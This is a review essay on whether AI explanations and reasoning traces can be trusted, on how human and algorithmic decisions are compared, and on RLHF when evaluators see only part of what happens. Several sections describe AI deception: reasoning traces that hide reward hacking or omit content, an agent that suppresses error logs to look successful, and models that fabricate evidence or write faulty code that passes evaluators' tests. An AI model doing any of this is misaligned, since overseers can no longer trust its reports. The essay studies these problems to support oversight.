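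On one account, introspection in a strong sense has two conditions. The model's report must depend on its internal state in a way that the input alone can't explain, which is this account's version of privileged access. The model must also represent that state *as* a state, for example as "my answer was a guess". The second condition rules out cases like sentiment analysis, where a model that labels a review as angry reads the label off its internal state, but nobody would call that introspection.

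Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a language model descriptions of actions, some of them morally wrong. For each description, they computed a number from the model's internal state, then sorted the numbers into two groups. They showed the model some descriptions with their group labels and asked it to label new ones. It did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own state.

Singh and colleagues suspected that the labels tracked only whether the action was wrong, which anyone can see from the description. They repeated the experiment with labels based on a pattern in the model's internal state that was unrelated to the text's meaning. The model's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the experiment, a simple classifier that saw only the words, before any layer of the model had processed them, did as well as the model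 or better. The first control is strict, however, because a model might be able to report on the states that drive its decisions and still fail on an arbitrary pattern that it never uses.

In a second experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) studied conflicts between a fact a model has learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and a text claiming that the capital is Rome. The model had to predict which of the two was stronger in its internal state, using three labels. Llama 3 was right 46% of the time on one set of labels and 54% on another. A simple classifier that saw only pairs such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time on the same sets.

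Lindsey's 2025 experiment at Anthropic is harder to dismiss. Lindsey took a pattern that represents a concept, added it directly to a Claude model's intermediate values, and asked the model whether anything had interfered with its state. The model could sometimes tell, even though the input contained no sign of the change. Singh and colleagues accept that this meets the first condition. They object that "something altered my state" and "something is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials, so the correct answers don't show which one the model had detected.

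They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model toward a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as interference with their internal state, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude model that Lindsey used, because Anthropic doesn't give outsiders access to it, so that model could still do better. But they argue that even perfect detection would not meet their second condition. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the internal values got too large, and often be right.

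The second condition matters less than the first to a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused them. Singh and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features, then asked the models how much each feature counted. The reports were accurate, and controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred the weights from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge in training rather than observed themselves as they decided. Either would satisfy the applicant, as long as the bank hadn't trained its model to give false explanations.

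The review also cites Binder and colleagues (2024), who found that a model predicted its own behavior better than another model with the same information could. But they had trained it for that task, and it may have made its predictions by simulating its own answer. An auditor with black-box access could get the same information by submitting the altered application. Song and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that accounts for this by counting a model's report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

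### When a trace has to carry the reasoning

A reasoning trace can show how a model reached an answer, even if the model can't introspect, because the model needed the text to reach that answer.

Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each new word. Each layer can use the results of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many successive steps the model can complete before producing a word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

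Suppose a prompt lists hundreds of people and the person each reports to, and asks who is 200 levels above Ana. The model has to find Ana's manager before it can look up the manager's manager. If it has too few layers for 200 lookups, it has to write some of the names before it can answer, and an observer who reads the trace can follow the search. If the question is who is two levels above Ana, the model may have the answer before it writes anything. Any trace it then writes could be a reconstruction, or could contain reasons that played no part in producing the answer.

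*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, argues that reasoning traces in human language offer an unusual chance to spot a model's intention to misbehave, but warns that this chance may not last. In support of the first point, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can catch far more misbehavior than looking at a model's actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from the same project, reports that longer traces usually reveal more.

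Experimenters who have the trace can test whether the answer depends on it. *Lie to Me* describes three ways to do this:

- Cut the trace short and have the model answer from what is left. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the rest.
- Insert a mistake. If the answer changes accordingly, the model was using that step.
- Paraphrase the trace. If the answer gets worse, the model may have relied on the exact wording as well as on the meaning that a reader would see.

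*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* tests whether a single reasoning step is necessary for the model's answer and whether it is sufficient. The method requires only black-box access, so the researchers could apply it to closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus.

A model that does better with a reasoning trace than without one isn't necessarily using the steps in it, because the text may help for a reason unrelated to its content. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to the end of each prompt and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answer without writing any reasoning. Its accuracy on competition math rose by about 12 percentage points from a baseline of 77%. The numbers carried no information about the problems, but they gave the model more positions at which to compute.

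### How much models can do without writing

Traces are most informative on tasks that a model can't do without them, and the number of such tasks is falling. Researchers measure what a model can do without a trace by its time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model gets right half the time. Ward, Gould and Woodruff found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that this horizon had doubled roughly every year and was about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

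In December 2026, AISI published results from its own tests on math problems. According to 凤凰网科技, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student competitor an estimated 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models that AISI tested had only solved problems that would take up to about six minutes. In the technical report on these tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

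*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, 37 sets in all. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, but the improvement was very uneven:

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Competition math | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
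| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

The chains had up to ten lookups, so Astra no longer has to write down the names in a search of that length.

Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets, which made its time horizon hard to estimate. On the short-answer tasks, the usual calculation gave two and a half hours, with almost no upper limit on the uncertainty. The researchers then assumed that Astra would fail completely on ten imaginary sets of longer tasks, and got about 19 minutes. Their rough estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour. A reader objected in the comments that nothing supports the assumption of complete failure, and that the data only justify a figure above 8 minutes. Even the low end came sooner than the researchers had expected, since earlier in 2026 they had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

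For a success rate of 80% instead of 50%, the estimated horizon was only one to two minutes, so Astra may not be able to do a given 20-minute task without a written trace. But if a loan officer can decide an application in ten minutes, the bank can no longer assume that a model like Astra needs a trace to do the same. The model might have decided to refuse the application before it wrote anything about the applicant's debts.

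OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning. One cause is better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity, which is *e* to the power of the average surprisal per token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. The study found that this ability is greater in models with lower perplexity and in models with certain changes to their architecture. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity.

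This is awkward for developers, because lower perplexity is also much of what they want. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) calls progress in predicting text the key to understanding advances in AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become still harder to monitor, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI told Mills that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that the company didn't intend this.

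OpenAI's study also found that models can get better at controlling what they write in a trace through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results, and through training on text written by other models. In March 2026, OpenAI had found that models struggled to control their traces. By December, AISI found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI told the models what to omit, so the result doesn't show how often they omit content unprompted.

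OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect measures of what an observer can learn from a trace. A more direct measure is how often a trace contains incriminating information when the model misbehaves. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's documentation for Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" on such tests compared with previous models.

Developers can make traces less informative by rewarding models for how the traces look. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a Google experiment on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task properly. In a small training run that put pressure on the trace, the share of reward hacks not mentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process had no access to the trace, that share stayed about the same. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded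 traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear harm, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Training can also make reasoning traces more revealing. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards traces for being informative about the model's own output. It made traces more revealing in all three models tested, whose traces had become less so for different reasons, such as training to keep them short. Because the method doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular observer, it gives the model less incentive to learn what an observer overlooks.

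### When users see only a summary

Most of these tests require the reasoning trace, which many users never get. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 read the facts of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, write a legal assessment of each and predict whether the court had found a violation. OpenAI charges by the token for the reasoning that precedes such an answer but doesn't show it, though customers may get a short summary.

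Raina and colleagues compared three prompts on 22 cases. One prompt gave little guidance, one set out the steps an expert would follow, and one had the model work out the steps from the court's official guide.

| Prompt | Hidden reasoning (average tokens billed) | Visible answer (average tokens) | Hidden share of total | Cases with an empty summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little guidance | 1,709 | 1,341 | 56% | 50% |
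| Expert's steps | 2,016 | 963 | 68% | 20% |
| Official guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 74% | 7% |

So more than half of what the model generated was invisible, and with the first prompt, half the cases didn't even have a summary. The bill shows that the model did a lot of work on a case, but not whether that work was related to the legal argument in the answer.

Raina and colleagues left the summaries out of their evaluation because a summary may not faithfully represent the trace. Instead, they had three law students rate the visible assessments. The expert's steps raised the average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But the model's predictions matched the court's decision in 17 of the 22 cases with those steps and 18 with little guidance. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 17. The sample is too small to rank the prompts by accuracy, but the more thorough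 assessments didn't come with noticeably better predictions.

A lawyer who uses the model can't shorten the hidden trace or insert a mistake into it to see whether the answer changes. The lawyer can still run a hint test by adding a misleading remark to the facts. But if the prediction changes and the summary doesn't mention the remark, the lawyer can't tell whether the trace left it out or only the summary did.

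The prediction test still works, because it needs only some text and the model's later answers. The lawyer could show colleagues the model's assessment of one case, ask them what the model will predict if two of the facts change, and then submit the altered case. If the colleagues are no more accurate than people who saw only the original prediction, the assessment is a poor guide to how the model decides.

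## Comparing human and AI judgements when each sees different facts

Even if a bank's model gives no usable explanation of its decisions, a loan officer can compare them with her own. Suppose she would approve an applicant whom the model refuses. She can't tell from the two decisions which is wrong, because she has talked to the applicant and the model has only the application form.

Researchers use *Y* for the outcome that the person and the model both try to predict, such as whether a loan applicant will default, and *X* for the facts the model receives. *Z* stands for the facts that affect the outcome but never reach the model, which machine learning researchers call unobservables. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can often observe some of them. For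 example, a worker on a child welfare hotline hears what the caller says, while the model has only administrative records.

### What a disagreement can mean

Suppose the model estimates a 12% chance that the applicant will fail to repay, and the officer would still approve the loan. The officer may have seen a job contract that isn't on the form. She may have been charmed by the applicant's manners, which have no bearing on repayment. Or she may accept the 12% estimate and think the bank should take the risk. The record is the same in all three cases, so we can't tell from the estimate and the approval whether the officer has useful extra information.

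UChicago Crime Lab (2024) faced this difficulty when it asked whether New York City judges make systematic mistakes about which defendants will miss their court dates. A judge who releases a high-risk young defendant may have misjudged the risk, but may also prefer to be lenient with young people or know something about the defendant that isn't in the data.

Knowing the outcomes helps, but comparing accuracy is not enough. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, show that an expert can be much less accurate than a model and still have information that no model could get from the recorded facts. In a simplified version of their example, the outcome is *X* + *Z*, where *X* is 10 or −10 and *Z* is 1 or −1. The model receives only *X* and predicts that number. The expert knows both numbers but makes a crude prediction, adding 1 for each positive number and subtracting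 1 for each negative one.

| *X* | *Z* | Outcome | Model's prediction | Expert's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| 10 | −1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| −10 | 1 | −9 | −10 | 0 |
| −10 | −1 | −11 | −10 | −2 |

The model's predictions are always off by 1 and the expert's by 9. But when the model predicts 10, the expert's prediction shows whether the outcome will be 11 or 9. Someone with both predictions could be right every time, and a bank that replaced the expert with the model because the model is more accurate would lose the information needed to do that.

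### Outcomes that depend on the decision

The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Courts have the same problem with bail, because if a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A label is the outcome recorded for a case, and the labels are selective because the human's decisions determine which cases have one.

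The labelled cases are not a random sample. Suppose judges detain defendants with long criminal records unless a supportive family is in the courtroom, and nobody records the family's presence. The released defendants with long records will mostly have such families. A model that predicts accurately for them may badly underestimate the risk of the detained defendants with long records.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that made very small loans and wanted to use machine learning. Repayment data showed whether the model or the loan officer was right when the model would have refused someone the officer had approved, but there were no such data for people the officer had refused and the model would have approved.

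Data from another source can narrow the range of possible values for missing outcomes. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) examines breast cancer in 54,746 younger British women. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. These data don't show how many of the other women had cancer, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.5% (if none did) to 50.5% (if all did). Public health statistics put it at about 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women without a mammogram. That rate doesn't show which of them were at risk, so Balachandar and colleagues also had to assume that some facts affect who gets tested only through the risk of disease.

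### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed contraction, a method for comparing a model with human decision-makers without guessing missing outcomes. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others.

Suppose two judges have comparable caseloads of 100 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk and detains the 20 riskiest, leaving 70 released, as many as the strict judge released. Suppose also that 10 of those 20 had failed to return to court.

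| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Lenient judge's cases after the model detains 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| Released and failed | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| Released and returned | 72 | 58 | 62 |
| Detained | 10 | 30 | 30 |

At the same release rate, 8 defendants fail under the model and 12 under the strict judge. The lenient judge released everyone in the model's group, so all their outcomes are on record. The auditor doesn't need to know what the strict judge noticed in the courtroom, because any useful information the judge had would already have lowered the judge's count of 12 failures.

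The comparison requires the judges' caseloads to be alike, which random assignment would ensure on average. If the strict judge gets the most difficult defendants, 12 failures might be a good result. The comparison also assumes that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge ordered the release. And it needs many more cases than this example has. With 100 cases per judge, the standard error of the difference is about 4.2 failures, so a gap of 4 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 cases per judge and the same proportions, the gap would be 400 and the standard error about 42.

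Contraction can't evaluate a model that releases more people than the most lenient judge. If the model released 95 of the 100 defendants, including everyone the lenient judge released, the number of failures would be between 18 and 23, because five of those people have no recorded outcome.

The 8 failures also don't result from the model's decisions alone. The lenient judge had already detained ten people, perhaps because of something the model couldn't detect. Suppose a model deciding all 100 cases itself would release four of those ten and instead detain four others, one of whom had failed. It would then have between 7 and 11 failures, depending on how many of the four newly released people failed, which is still fewer than the strict judge's 12. If it released six of the ten and instead detained six others, one of whom had failed, the range would be 7 to 13, and the comparison would no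 longer show which was better.

### What a randomized trial adds

A court that does not want an algorithm to make decisions by itself can still choose at random which cases come with an algorithm's recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that researchers can use such a trial to measure how much the recommendations change the number of wrong decisions, even though the total remains unknown.

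In the example, nobody knows how many people either judge detained needlessly. But if the caseloads are comparable, they contain about the same number of people who would have returned to court. The lenient judge released 72 of these people and the strict judge 58, so the strict judge needlessly detained about 14 more. The strict judge also released 6 fewer people who failed to return. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the strict judge made about 8 more mistakes. The same subtraction can compare cases with and without a recommendation, provided the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

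Ben-Michael and colleagues ran a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, and analyzed interim data from 1,891 hearings. The algorithm used the defendant's age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when they didn't see it and in about 25% when they did. The recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judges' decisions.

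The algorithm alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes. It tended to impose cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The algorithm decided no cases alone in the trial, so this comparison is harder and can only give a range. D'Amour explains that the width of the range depends on the cases where the judge was strict and the algorithm lenient, which made up 9.4% of the hearings without a recommendation. Either the judge or the algorithm was right in each, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, these cases alone leave a range about 19 percentage points wide. But the algorithm was stricter in another 20.7% of the hearings, and the recorded outcomes for those defendants made the comparison more informative.

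Combining two groups can narrow the range further. Suppose a bank randomly divides its applicants between a careful loan officer and a permissive one, and a model would approve 80 out of every 100 applicants. These invented numbers cover only the applicants the model would approve:

| | Careful officer | Permissive officer | Best lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid | 55 | 50 | 55 |
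| Approved and failed to repay | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Unknown | 22 | 18 | 13 |

Since the groups are comparable, at least 55 of the 80 would repay and at least 12 would not. That leaves 13 unknown, compared with 18 if the bank used only the permissive officer's records. Contraction starts from the most lenient decision-maker and would not produce this improvement.

Without a trial, researchers usually have to assume more. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of answers when the decision-maker may know more than the records contain. To get a single answer, it assumes that among people with the same recorded facts, those with a known outcome are as risky as those without one. That assumption is false if the officer approved some applicants because of a job contract that isn't in the file.

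### When the label is not the goal

So far, *Y* has been the outcome that the decision-makers care about, but often it is only a proxy label for that outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. A hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but trains its model to predict the cost of their care. A court cares about new crimes but has data on re-arrests, and an employer cares about job performance but has supervisors' reviews.

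Suppose a nurse and a model each choose one of two patients for extra help. One patient is very ill but lives far from any clinic, and her care will cost $2,000 next year. The other is less ill but sees doctors often, at a cost of $6,000. The nurse picks the patient who is more ill, and the model picks the one whose care will cost more. The model picked the wrong patient, but its choice counts as correct when judged by cost. More data wouldn't correct this error if living far from a clinic lowers costs for many ill patients. Guerdan and colleagues cite a real case in which a poor choice of label produced racial disparities in access to health care.

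The decision itself can also change the label. When the label is medical cost, for example, a treatment program may improve a patient's health but worsen her label by raising her costs.

Contraction can also give misleading results when the label is a proxy. If a court counts re-arrests as failures and the police make more arrests in one district, a model can reduce recorded failures by detaining people from that district, even if they commit no more crimes than anyone else. A judge who ignores the district would look less accurate. An auditor therefore needs some evidence that the label measures what the judge and the model were both trying to predict before treating a difference in accuracy as a difference in knowledge.

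### Detecting information that the model lacks

Alur and colleagues also developed a statistical test for whether experts know something that isn't in the recorded facts:

1. Pair up cases whose recorded facts are as similar as possible.
2. Measure the total error of the expert's predictions.
3. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, then measure the total error again.
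4. Repeat this many times and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

If an expert uses only the recorded facts, swapping their decisions between two cases with matching records should make little difference to their accuracy. Suppose there are ten pairs of patients with matching records, one patient in each pair needed to stay in hospital, and a doctor admitted only that patient every time. Coin flips would choose correctly in all ten pairs only about once in 1,024 tries, so the doctor almost certainly noticed something that isn't in the records.

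Alur and colleagues used the test on emergency room decisions about patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score with nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test still gave strong evidence that the physicians used relevant information that the score didn't include. The test doesn't show which patients this information helped them judge, so a physician who disagrees with the score about one patient can't cite it as proof of being right. Two patients rarely have identical records, so the physicians may sometimes have responded to small recorded differences instead.

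Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city had good reasons to override a bail algorithm. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to separate skill at prediction from a preference for leniency. They estimated the missing outcomes by extrapolating from judges with different release rates, who received cases almost at random.

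In a study of bail decisions, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. But the other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. The results were similar for several definitions of misconduct, so they are less likely to have come from a poor choice of label.

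Angelova and colleagues then built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' release decisions from recorded facts alone. The skilled judges did better than the algorithm's imitation of them, which suggests that they used relevant facts outside the record. The less skilled judges did worse than its imitation of them, so they probably added noise. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

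This can be consistent with the result from Dane County, where the algorithm did worse than the judges, because the two studies evaluated their algorithms differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the algorithm's recommendations as they stood, and these tended to be harsh. Angelova and colleagues adjusted their algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still make poor recommendations because its cut-off is in the wrong place.

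It is harder to detect experts' extra information when they try to change an outcome rather than predict it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, studied college advisers at Georgia State University, who used a risk algorithm and also met with students. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from a list of 20 actions, such as telling a student to see an instructor. Schechtman and colleagues found that five of the listed actions were related to later grades or to staying enrolled, among students with similar recorded facts. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted with information that an algorithm wouldn't have. The advisers' notes support this, since they often mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances.

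Schechtman and colleagues prove that observational data alone can't establish this kind of expertise. If advisers assigned tutoring at random and it worked, the tutored students would get better grades, and the advisers' choices would pass the test even though the advisers had used no information. An experiment that randomly replaced some of these choices could separate the effect of tutoring from the advisers' skill in choosing who gets it.

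Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, considers a decision-maker and a rival adviser, one of whom knows everything the other knows and something useful that the other doesn't. Observers see results only for the options the decision-maker chose, and each side wants the observers to pick it as the better informed. If both choose at the same time, a scoring rule can identify the better-informed side in the long run. If one side responds to the other's choice, no scoring rule can do this in general. When the choice is between a safe option and a risky one, such as refusing or granting a loan, a scoring rule can do it if the adviser goes first but not if the decision-maker does.

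A decision-maker who wants to win such a test may make worse decisions. Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better-informed side and secure more than half of the benefit that the best decisions would bring, and choosing at random already achieves half. The problem is harder with the bank's model because it isn't competing in a test. If both sides choose what looks best to them, we can't tell from the data whether following the adviser would have been better.

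### Reminding people what the model cannot see

Even an expert with extra information may not know that the model lacks it. In interviews, child welfare workers said they were unsure which facts their model used. Holstein and colleagues later tested whether reminders would help people combine a model's predictions with their own knowledge.

In one study, 664 people estimated the sale prices of houses. They saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model that had only five of those facts. The model lacked the rating of the house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. Without these facts, its accuracy was about 70% instead of 81%. Each participant priced 12 houses and learned the true price after each one, then priced 12 more without feedback. One group got no reminder, one learned at the start which facts the model lacked, and one also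 got a reminder with every house.

The constant reminders changed how people made their estimates. Holstein and colleagues fitted a formula that predicted each estimate from the model's price and the three missing facts. Its average squared error was about half as large for the group with constant reminders. The difference came from participants who had browsed homes a lot, who otherwise tended to rely less on the model. One participant described assuming that the model's price reflected average values for the missing facts, then adjusting it up or down.

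The reminders did not make the estimates significantly more accurate, however. In every group, participants came closer to the true prices than the model did:

| Group | How much closer than the model, on average |
|---|---|
| No reminder | $17,466 |
| Reminder at the start | $15,560 |
| Reminder at the start and with every house | $20,226 |

Among less experienced participants, the single reminder at the start increased errors. They may have realized that they should adjust the model's price but not known by how much.

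One likely reason for the lack of improvement is that participants could easily figure out the task without reminders. There were only eight facts, and feedback on the first 12 houses showed participants where the model went wrong. In their comments at the end, 80% mentioned using at least one of the missing facts. A loan officer who has forty facts and must wait years to learn whether a borrower repays might benefit more from a reminder. But she would also have to find the relevant facts herself, while the participants saw the value of every missing fact.

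An organization can also decide in advance which facts to leave to people. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which a child protection agency gave its algorithm only a family's history and left the current concerns to its workers. The workers and the algorithm complemented each other, and the paper suggests that this division may have helped, partly by reminding workers that their own diligence mattered. To test that explanation, the agency would need to compare the algorithm with a version that also received the current concerns.

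## Training and supervising a system whose work is only partly seen

The loan officers, judges and advisers in these comparisons assessed the same cases as a model that had finished training. People also judge the outputs of systems still in training, and a fact they can't see then affects what the system learns to do. These evaluators work under partial observability, meaning they see only part of what a system did or of its results.

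Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two outputs and choose the better one. The developer fits a reward model, which predicts these choices by giving each output a score, and then trains the system to produce outputs with high scores. The usual theory assumes that people choose more consistently the more the two outputs differ in value. In its simplest form,

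P(the person prefers *a* to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*)))

where *G* is the value to the person of everything that happened. If someone prefers *a* to *b* 73% of the time, *a* is worth 1 more than *b*. Enough comparisons therefore reveal every difference in value, which is all the developer needs to work out which behavior is best. But this only works if the person sees everything that happened. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's summary of ten web pages has usually not read the pages.

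### Training for what looks good

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens without that assumption. In its model, the AI system sees the full state of its environment, while the person sees only observations, such as a log file. From the log, the person assigns a probability to each thing that could have happened, then judges the log by the average value of those possibilities, weighted by probability. Unlike with selective labels, the outcome exists and the system can see it. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF, given unlimited comparisons, favors whatever behavior looks best on average to a person who judges this way.

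In a simplified example, an AI agent installs software and a person scores the result after reading the log. A working installation is worth 1 and a failed one 0. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so a clean log could follow either a success or a hidden failure. The person believes with probability 0.8 that a clean log means success, so a hidden failure gets an expected score of 0.8. A displayed failure scores 0, so training favors the command that hides errors.

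Suppose installations work half the time, and that after a success the agent can print a long record proving it. The person would rather not read the record, so a success with a record is worth only 0.9.

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as it looks to the person | Overestimation | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |
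| Installs and hides errors | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Does nothing and leaves a clean log | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Installs, shows errors, prints a record | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Installs, hides errors, prints a record | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0 |

The overestimation error is how much better an outcome looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look better. The underestimation error is how much worse it looks than it is, or zero if it doesn't look worse. The table averages both over successes and failures. A hidden failure looks 0.8 too good and happens half the time, so the average overestimation error is 0.40. A success with a clean log looks 0.2 too bad and also happens half the time, so the average underestimation error is 0.10.

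Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behavior by comparing what the agent does with a reference, usually the behavior that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation raises the average overestimation error and also makes the agent look better overall.
- Overjustification lowers the average underestimation error but also lowers the true value.

Installing and hiding errors is deceptive inflation compared with installing and showing them. Printing the record is overjustification, because the person gets a more accurate picture but is worse off. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. The behavior in the last row of the table combines both faults, and training would select it because it looks best.

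Their theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. Suppose the behavior that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best behavior doesn't look best. Then the behavior that looks best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short, because for any behavior

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

The behavior that looks best to evaluators appears more valuable than the truly best behavior but is actually less valuable. This is possible only if evaluators overestimate its value more, or underestimate it less, than they do for the truly best behavior.

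A more suspicious evaluator can still reward an agent for hiding failures. In the original example, the agent has installed one program, which is worth 1, and can try to install a second. A success brings the total to 11 and leaves a message in the log. A displayed failure brings it to −4, and a hidden one to −5, since the evaluator dislikes cover-ups. A log with no message about the second program could mean that the agent stopped after the first or that it hid a failure. An evaluator who gives a cover-up probability *q* would value this log at 1 − 6*q*. That is higher than the −4 for a displayed failure until *q* reaches 5/6, so training favors hiding a failure over displaying it unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure of a cover-up.

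Now suppose the person is 90% sure, and the second installation works only 10% of the time. The agent should stop after the first program, for a total of 1, but to this person, stopping looks worth −4.4. Trying the second installation openly is worth −2.5 on average, and the person values it correctly. So training selects an installation that will probably fail, only because trying it openly shows that the agent isn't hiding one. Lang and colleagues confirmed this by training simple agents on the choices of a simulated person.

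### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

These agents had only a few possible actions, and a formula stood in for the person. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested human evaluators. They trained a small language model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. The evaluators had the story, two possible answers and the model's argument, but only three minutes to decide which answer was right. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, so time limited what the evaluators could check.

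RLHF hardly changed how often the model was right, but it made the wrong answers more convincing. With a reward model built for this task, evaluators approved 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before. With a reward model based on general chatbot ratings, the share rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The trained model sometimes made up evidence and attributed it to the story. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code, yet the share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points. They typically wrote only two or three simple tests per program, and the model had learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

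Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code behind these results. According to their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the reward models never received the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. During training, the language model received only the first few hundred tokens of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. It ended up answering "A" nearly every time or "B" nearly every time.

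Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but may not fully explain the original result. They didn't rerun the training with the other reward model or repeat the study with human evaluators.

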